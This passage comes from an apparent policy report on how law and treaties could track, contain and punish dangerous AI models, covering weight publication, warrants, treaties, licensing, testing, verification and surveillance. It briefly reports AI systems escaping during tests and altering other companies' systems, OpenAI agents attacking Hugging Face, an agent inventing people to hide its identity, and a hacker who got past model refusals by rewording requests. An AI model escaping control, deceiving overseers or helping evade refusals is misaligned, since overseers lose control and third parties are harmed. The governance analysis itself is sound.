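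Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over encryption programs he wanted to post online for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It also recognised that code does something when a computer runs it, so the government can regulate it more easily than a book. A rule can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

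The government's side can win, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* showed in 2001. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody can read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 that way. But researchers do learn from one another's weights by running and altering them, and they publish weights partly so that others can check their results. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. The closest recent case is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which involved a chatbot's answers rather than the publication of a model. In 2025,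 at an early stage of that lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the answers as protected speech.

If weights count as speech, a rule requiring every developer to get a licence before publishing them would be hard to defend, because it looks like the one in *Bernstein*. A narrower ban on models that have failed a test for a specific danger would be easier to defend, since the government could argue, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the model does. Rules for chip sellers and hosting providers would raise fewer First Amendment problems, although a court might object if their real aim were to stop people publishing. The First Amendment wouldn't protect someone who used a model to commit fraud.

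### Export rules on published weights

The US Commerce Department's export rules generally do not cover software or technology that the public can obtain and share without restriction. An American company might need a licence to send secret weights to a customer in China, but it can usually post the same weights on a public website without one.

The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it tried to control model weights directly. Its January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

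The result is strange if the aim is containment, because a single private transfer can break the law while publication to the whole world is legal. A licence has little purpose once everyone has the file, but that doesn't justify exempting the first publication. The department has made an exception to the exclusion since 2020, requiring licences to put certain files for 3D-printed guns on the internet. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, but a developer would probably challenge it in court, arguing that the weights are speech.

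### Warrants to search or alter a computer

Police who suspect that a model is involved in a crime may want to search a computer remotely. In the United States, they normally need a warrant from a judge in the district where the computer is. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let judges authorise remote searches outside their own district if the suspect has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in at least five of the country's 94 federal judicial districts.

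The FBI has used such warrants to alter computers as well as search them. In 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left behind small programs that let them return. A court in Texas allowed the FBI to copy and delete these programs on hundreds of American servers without telling the owners first.

A similar warrant might help contain an AI that had escaped and copied itself onto servers it had hacked, provided investigators knew which servers to name. The owners wouldn't have agreed to host the weights, the copies would be evidence of a crime, and the rule would allow one warrant to cover many districts if the break-ins had spread widely enough.

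It would be much less useful for recalling an open-weight model that people had downloaded. A warrant has to concern evidence of a crime, the proceeds of one, items that are illegal to possess, or property used or intended for use in a crime. A lawfully published model on an ordinary user's laptop is none of these. Before police could delete it, the legislature would have to make possession illegal, and officers would then need reason to believe that laptop had a copy. A warrant to search every computer in the country for the model would violate the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched.

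British police can also hack into computers in serious cases. They need a warrant from a senior officer, which a judicial commissioner must approve beforehand unless the case is urgent. These warrants are for obtaining information, so police who also wanted to delete an AI system's weights would probably need authority under a different law.

Remote searches easily cross borders by accident. In 2015, the FBI took over a child abuse website whose users hid their addresses, and used a single warrant from Virginia to identify them. The FBI's software reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. An American judge can't normally authorise a search in another country, but the FBI didn't know where the computers were until it searched them. Several courts later held that the warrant was invalid even for computers in other parts of the United States, although most still admitted the evidence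 because the agents had acted in good faith.

### Getting evidence from another country

When police know that a computer is in another country, they usually have to ask that country for help. The main treaty for such requests is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. About 80 countries have joined it, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but China and Russia have not.

Members can ask one another to preserve data quickly, before a company deletes it. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days to give the requesting country time to prepare a formal request. In 2014, the committee that oversees the convention found that replies to formal requests normally took six to 24 months. That may be fast enough for a prosecution, but it is too slow to contain a system that can copy itself in minutes.

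The convention also requires members to ban the supply of programs designed mainly for hacking, if the supplier intends others to commit crimes with them. An ordinary open-weight model wouldn't count, because it has many lawful uses. A version adapted for hacking and sold on a criminal forum might count, and the seller could then face charges in most member countries even if he had never hacked anyone.

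A newer United Nations convention could cover countries that stayed out of the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 70 countries, including China and Russia, signed it in Hanoi the following October. It takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. It would let countries ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes unrelated to hacking. Human rights groups object that repressive governments could use it to pursue critics abroad. A country can refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, so the protection for critics depends largely on each government's willingness to refuse.

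Neither convention creates an international police force. Officers in one country still can't arrest people or seize servers in another without its permission.

### One model, three countries

Suppose a developer in country A publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. A hosting provider in country B runs the model. A user in country C pays for access and uses it to break into a local hospital's computers and demand a ransom. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention.

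| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Can question the developer | Can order the provider to hand over records | Can search the user's home and devices |
| Containing | Can stop further publication if its law allows | Can cut off the user or seize the server | Can arrest the user and perhaps block the provider |
| Punishing | Can punish the developer if the release broke the law | Can punish the provider if it knowingly helped or broke other rules | Can prosecute the user |

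The police in C have the strongest case, because the user and the victim are both there. They should ask B to preserve the provider's records immediately and then send a formal request for them. If the user agrees to give them his password, the convention lets them log in and read his account on the server in B without asking B's government. If he refuses, they can't just hack the server, because that would normally infringe B's sovereignty and could be a crime under its law.

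The authorities in B can do the most to stop the ongoing attack. They can have the provider close the account, and perhaps take the whole model offline if a court agrees. The user could then open an account with a provider in a fourth country, where the process would start again.

The developer in A has probably done nothing illegal. To convict him of assisting the attack, C would usually have to show that he knew of the user's plans or intended to help with such crimes, and publishing a general-purpose model doesn't show that. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and many countries don't extradite their own citizens. If C were in the EU, the AI Office could fine the developer for breaking the AI Act, but not for the attack on the hospital. Even if A ordered him to remove the model from his website, the provider in B would still have its copy.

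Police access to evidence depends heavily on which countries are involved. Suppose the developer is in China, the provider is in the United States and the user is in Britain. British police can use the 2022 data agreement to order the provider's records directly. They would have no such route to the developer's records, because China is outside the Budapest Convention, but the user could probably be convicted without them. If the provider were also in China, the evidence on the user's devices would matter much more.

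If the user ran the model at home, country B would not be involved and would hold no records of the user's activity, but police in C wouldn't need help from abroad to search the user's computer. If an AI agent had attacked the hospital on its own, there might be no user in C to arrest. Police would have to trace the attack to whoever was running the agent, and a prosecutor would still have to show what that person intended.

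## What new bodies and rules have been proposed?

Proposals to fill the gaps in today's law range from a new police unit to a treaty that allows air strikes on data centres. The lighter proposals deal with people who commit crimes or companies that release models, and only the stricter ones would limit who may train a model.

### A specialist crime unit

In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, urged the Home Office to fund an AI Crime Taskforce. The proposal comes from *AI and Serious Online Crime*, the institute's report with Lancaster University. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the unit would sit inside the National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against organised crime, and act as a single point of contact. It would collect data from all British police forces on how criminal groups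 use AI, and work with companies and the security services to make AI harder for criminals to adopt. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* adds that the taskforce would keep a central database of the tools criminals misuse, and that the report also recommends a working group on AI crime at Europol.

The database could provide information that companies such as OpenAI can't, because they can report only on their own services. Police who examine seized laptops could record which open-weight models they find, and after a year or two the government would have a better idea of how many criminals run their own models.

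The taskforce would need no new powers, so it would be easy to set up but would have the same limits as the police do now. It could help track and punish people who commit crimes with AI, but it would have no reason to look for a group that trains a dangerous model in secret and has not yet used it. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reports that the agency promised to "closely examine" the idea of a taskforce. The police have since gained an AI threat hub, which may do some of the taskforce's work.

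### Testing before release

When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, some American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

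In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using these models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that he had already called in June for third parties to run such tests and for the government to be able to block models that fail.

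This rule could contain a new model because it would apply while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. MacCarthy thinks the voluntary US reviews leave out open-weight models partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which he thinks is no reason to exempt it from review.

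Mandatory tests would miss a group that never releases its model and anyone who already has an older model's weights. Some systems also escape during testing, as Muse Spark 1.1 and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so the tests need to run on secure computers. A national requirement would also miss foreign developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

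#### Do tests favour large firms?

Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models would benefit if governments scrutinized open ones more closely. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but does not want AI companies to set the thresholds alone. The firm's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also warns that limits on capable models can hurt defenders. The commercial models available to Hugging Face's defenders refused some hacking tasks they needed, while OpenAI had reduced its own agents' refusals for the test.

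The exemption addresses much of the complaint about cost, but the same test would still burden open-weight developers more. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a filter and restored the model within three weeks. A company that has published its weights can't do that, so it would need a wider margin of safety before release and might have to keep a model closed that a competitor could sell. This would help Anthropic commercially, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

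Mishcon de Reya objects more broadly that keeping weights closed only delays the spread of capabilities, because other developers catch up and thieves steal models. That is probably right, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Licences for developers, registers for models and agents

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before building a powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and take licences away from developers who broke safety rules. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a similar plan that September, but Congress did not adopt it.

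A large laboratory would find it hard to avoid a licensing rule, because it has premises, investors and customers. The agency could contain a dangerous project by withdrawing its licence, and the threat of losing it might deter carelessness. A secret group would not apply for a licence, so somebody would have to find it by existing means, such as chip records and informants.

Registration requires less of developers, who only have to tell the authority that a model exists. China already requires this for many public AI services. Some researchers want to extend the idea to agents. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent carry an identifier, so that a website or bank dealing with it could find out who was responsible for it. If OpenAI's agents had carried one in July, Hugging Face might have known within minutes whom to call. But an agent trying to hide would drop its identifier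 or pose as a person, as the agent in UK AISI's test did when it invented several people.

#### What would happen to an unlicensed hobbyist?

Altman's plan and the senators' plan would not affect most hobbyists, because both concerned powerful models and large projects. If a country required a licence to alter any model, someone who fine-tuned one at home without a licence could be punished. The penalty would depend on the law, but a first offence seems likely to bring a fine and the loss of the computer, and building a tool for crime seems likely to bring prison.

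The regulator would first have to learn about the altered model. The hobbyist might publish it, rent chips from a company that reports its customers, or annoy someone enough to be reported. Police might also find the model while searching the computer for something else. Radio regulators can find an unlicensed station by following its signal, but a model on a home computer sends out no signal. A hobbyist who kept quiet would probably never hear from the regulator. Researchers and small companies who want to publish under their own names would be most affected.

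### A treaty to limit training

The most detailed of the strict plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman also works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building an AI clever enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers don't think licensing is enough, because regulators don't know how to make such a system safe either.

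The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. Existing models would stay in use, since Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights, but further training of them could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

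#### Registering the chips

Every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these clusters, and would then update the list every 90 days. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the building where they are installed.

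The two limits are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. At the slower speed per chip assumed earlier for the 32,000-chip cluster, the same runs would take about 18 days and five years.

The chip limit would affect more people than it seems to. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have a server with eight B200 chips, roughly 18 H100-equivalents, so each server would need registering. The draft also counts a cluster as over the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to hold the whole model on AI chips at home would exceed that limit, though a compressed version could fit.

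Finding the clusters is the hard part. Governments could demand reports from owners, check sales records, question technicians and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble detecting a data centre of 100,000 H100s, and probably not much detecting one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is well below the size they are confident of detecting. Enforcing the treaty against a patient group with 50 chips in a warehouse would depend mainly on informants and luck.

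#### Enforcing the treaty

A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could ask for an inspection. The suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, and the other country could still use its spies, but this veto power is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other.

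Punishment would begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, countries could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters.

#### Banning research

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into training powerful models with less compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the level at which training would require permission, so the limits on chips would stop working unless training methods stopped improving.

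Under the draft, someone who strips the safeguards from a small model, as Palisade Research did in five minutes, might use about 10^17 FLOP on one H100, which is about a hundred-thousandth of the amount that needs approval. But a mathematician who publishes a better way to train models on scattered computers could be committing a crime, even without owning an AI chip. The draft lets each country set its own penalties, but Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite a 1946 US law that made leaking atomic secrets punishable by prison.

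They think this research is possible to police because few people can do it. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could interview and whose jobs they could track. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

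Developments since 2025 have weakened the plan. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training will no longer be enough once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Kimi K3 can already attack small company networks on its own, and the treaty would leave it in circulation, though it is not known to be that dangerous.

### How could states check on each other?

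Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked at this problem in a working paper for RAND. They propose six layers of checks, and believe that each could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully:

- security features inside AI chips, which keep a record of what the chips do
- taps on the cables between chips, which compare the traffic with the work the owner declared
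- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with rerunning part of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors would use the sensors to check what data centres declare. Suppose a data centre declares work that should take up 60% of its capacity, but its electricity use suggests that it is running at 90%. Inspectors would ask what the undeclared third of the work was. They would also repeat a sample of the declared training on a computer they trusted, to see whether it produced the same result.

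Several layers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time, and the three that rely on people would all miss it 12.5% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the real layers are not fully independent. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

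For now, states would have to rely mostly on the human layers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until engineers have made much more progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think physical inspections of data centres can often replace missing technology. Both approaches are for large projects. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit theirs to thousands of chips running for months, so they offer no way to check on a small team.

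### Is nuclear inspection a fair model?

Many of these ideas come from arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods and looks at how other fields, including nuclear security, have used them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

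The comparison works well for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are physical, expensive and difficult to make, and few companies can supply them. Inspectors can count them, seal them and monitor them with cameras. AI inspectors would also start with one advantage, because the largest data centres are already well known.

Nuclear-style inspection works much less well for AI models than for the chips that train them. Building another bomb takes more uranium or plutonium, but a model can be copied with only a disk. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it. Nobody can do the same with a model's weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors have also found traces of uranium in dust years after the work that left them, whereas a wiped chip holds no record of what it was used to train.

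Compute limits would also have to keep falling, whereas nuclear inspectors can keep using the same threshold because the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has not changed since 1945.

Even the nuclear system has failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. People still generally consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their own standard, their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one it copies. For more ordinary dangers, a treaty that limited how many groups could train a powerful model could still be worth having.

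### Threatening to sabotage rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without waiting for a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's work on AI models. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with a vastly superior AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none should try.

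A rival would escalate its sabotage in steps, starting by spying on the developer. It might then secretly corrupt the developer's training data or cause its chips to fail. Next it would launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally it would use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the attacker has the advantage, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage the construction too. They want states to agree on the steps in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

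The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. That was a threat to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, because of something a rival might be about to build. An unacceptable AI project is also harder to identify than a nuclear launch, because nobody outside can reliably tell a dangerous training run from a weather simulation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections would reduce the guesswork. If inspections didn't, a frightened government might bomb a harmless data centre, or decide too late that a project was dangerous.

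The effects of sabotage may not last. The Stuxnet program destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran installed more. An AI developer could keep copies of its weights in several countries and continue from any that survived. Still, a delay of a few months could matter in a close race, and governments would probably consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy.

None of this would deter a criminal gang or a small team with no large data centre to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and want to limit what such groups can obtain instead. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence for each sale and would have to name the buyer, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips had not been moved. Offenders could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on buying more. Countries would also agree never to allow the release of open-weight models with the skills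 of an expert virologist. This rule is narrow, and China has as much reason to want it as the United States does. It would need tests like those Amodei proposes, and it would have to take effect before the first such model was released.

### Who supports what?

Stricter proposals generally have less support. Chip tracking is the exception, because Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, though mainly to keep chips from China. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Attitudes may be changing a little. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and MacCarthy wrote in August that the American and Chinese governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. But both steps fall far short of allowing inspectors into each other's data centres.

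| Proposal | Large laboratory | Funded group that hides | Small team with a public model | Criminal user | Escaped AI | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Crime Taskforce | If it breaks the law | After a crime | After a crime | Yes | Might help trace it | The National Crime Agency promised to consider it |
| Tests before release | Yes | No | Rarely | No | No | Anthropic is in favour; US reviews are voluntary |
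| Developer licences | Yes | Only if someone finds it | Hard to enforce | No | No | Congress has not adopted them |
| Identifiers for agents | Yes | No | If it complies | No | Unlikely | Mostly researchers |
| Treaty on training and chips | Yes | If its cluster is large | Rarely | No | Fewer unwatched places to run | Too little, as its authors admit |
| Threats of sabotage | Yes | If a rival state finds it | No | No | No | No government has openly adopted them |
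| Chip-sale licences | Yes | Makes chips harder to get | Rarely | Rarely | No | Partly in export law |
| Ban on open virologist models | Yes | No | Future models only | Future models only | No | No international agreement |

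## How much surveillance would full containment need, and what is the alternative?

Every proposal so far would miss somebody. A chip registry would miss a person running a model on a laptop, and tests before release would miss models that people have already downloaded. To miss nobody, a government would have to watch far more people. Writers on dangerous technology were debating whether anything could justify that much surveillance long before anyone could download a capable AI model.

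### Giving up dangerous research

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made a well-known case for abandoning some research altogether. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. He also worried that small groups might need only knowledge to use them, without large facilities or rare materials like the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon.

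Joy rejected the idea of building defences because he thought nobody could finish them in time and they would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies. To enforce it, he wanted checks like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

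Biological weapons are a poor model for such checks. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, as Joy says, and an international convention followed in 1972. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, answered him more than once. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real. He supported narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and accepted regulation and some computer-assisted police surveillance. But he thought that banning a whole field would drive it underground, where only the least responsible people would work on it. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told Congress that giving up nanotechnology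 would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

Kurzweil's argument applies more strongly to a broad ban on AI than to a narrow one. Hospitals, banks and phone makers all use AI, and nobody has found a clear way to separate ordinary AI from dangerous AI. There is no clear precedent for the world permanently giving up a technology with so many uses. But training a leading model still takes a large building full of scarce chips, so a government could ban the largest training runs without policing every office. A ban on altering or running public models would come much closer to what Kurzweil feared.

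### If one person could destroy a city

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a more careful argument for very strong policing. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it is lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

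His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He blames three features of the present world:

- The police can't reliably prevent every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
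- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they are more than one in a million. Even one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment don't deter them. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one willing user of a sufficiently destructive technology is enough. If the knowledge is public and the materials are everywhere, the police have to catch each attacker while they are still preparing.

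To show what that might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag" and says the Orwellian sound is intentional.

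Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of economic output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not predict when the cost will fall that far. He thinks the system might save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should build such a system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh the harm. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and people who believe that everything is on record might become timid and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off until an emergency, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a worse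 government would only have to switch it on. He still considers this option because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Bostrom's premises, partly by arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That alone does not answer Bostrom, because in his worst cases a single person is enough. A better reply is that people who want to kill on a large scale have usually been bad at it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 killed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed a little over a dozen people.

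An AI model that made up for the mistakes of a group like Aum Shinrikyo would bring the world closer to what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. No published model is publicly known to let an untrained person do what Aum could not. Until one does, Bostrom's argument is a reason to prepare for that possibility, but it doesn't justify watching everyone now.

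### From data centres to living rooms

For AI, the amount of surveillance depends on which systems a government refuses to miss. The table starts with the largest.

| What the state watches | What it could find | What it would still miss | Who is under watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Training of leading models | Fine-tuning and downloaded models | Their owners and customers |
| Every sale and rental of AI chips | Most people who self-host the largest models | Models on ordinary computers | Companies, universities and some hobbyists |
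| Files and programs on every device | Known models on connected computers | Altered files and machines kept offline | Almost everyone |
| What people do at home | Most people who use a hidden machine | Agents that run with nobody present | Everyone |

The step from watching chips to watching devices is the largest, because it would monitor people who have nothing to do with AI. In August 2021, Apple announced a similar plan for a narrower purpose. Its software would compare photos on iPhones with a list of known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to Apple's online storage. Security researchers warned that governments could press the company to search for other things. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

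A search for forbidden models would raise the same worry and would be easy to evade. Someone could alter the model's file slightly, encrypt it, or move it to an old computer that never goes online. The police could catch many of these people with Bostrom's tag without breaking any encryption, because its cameras could film the keyboard and the screen. But the tag is worn by people, so it would not follow an AI agent that had escaped its developer.

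Even a perfect national monitoring system would not cover a model running on a foreign server. Bostrom argues that if one malicious use could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate monitoring, including a state whose constitution protects privacy. Full containment of a model that anyone can download would therefore need near-total surveillance in every country and an authority able to overrule any state that refused it.

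### The arithmetic of false alarms

Watching everyone is also different from recognising the dangerous people. Suppose the police monitor 10 million users of AI, 100 of whom are planning a serious crime. Their detector catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

Only about one in 1,000 flagged people is an offender. A hosting provider's prompt filter also flags mostly harmless conversations, but here the police would be suspecting innocent people.

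A second check would help a great deal if it used different evidence, such as the flagged people's purchases. With the same error rates, it would leave about 98 offenders and 1,000 innocent people, so one suspect in 11 would be guilty. A third check of the same quality would leave 97 offenders and ten innocent people.

But the police would have to look into the private lives of 100,000 innocent people to clear most of them. At half an hour per person, that would keep about 30 officers busy for a year. A government could easily afford this, so the cost would do little to restrain the system.

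Each further check also clears some offenders. The first detector has about a 37% chance of catching all 100 offenders (0.99^100), and the chance that two checks both flag all 100 is only 13%. Missing two offenders out of 100 would be an excellent result against fraud, but if any one offender could destroy a city, the system would probably have failed.

Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even by that standard, the first detector isn't good enough on its own, because it flags about 1,000 innocent people for each offender. Two checks would reduce that to about ten.

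Real checks would do worse than this, partly because they would not be independent. A biologist with an unusual project might look suspicious both to the software and to the officer who reads her orders. The 99% figure is also optimistic. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a cyber security newsletter by Uren, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his CV, which gave his full name, on a hacked computer from which he was launching attacks.

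He told the models that he was doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. A separate monitoring program might have caught more. But Uren points out that lawful security testing and criminal hacking look the same unless you know the user's intentions, and a more sensitive detector would also flag more lawful testers.

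### Abuse of power and the concentration of AI

Secret police used to need many people. In its last years, East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. AI can do much of the listening and reading, which removes a practical limit on how closely a state can watch its citizens.

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, says British intelligence agencies are probably using AI to translate and summarise material, build profiles of people and pick out important information from large collections of data. The group had to infer much of this from limited public information and from practice in other countries.

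Privacy International's legal findings are better supported. The agencies can be exempt from some safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and the group thinks the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. Its concern is surveillance with AI rather than the policing of AI, but a force that policed AI would need similar tools to watch millions of users, and might get similar exemptions.

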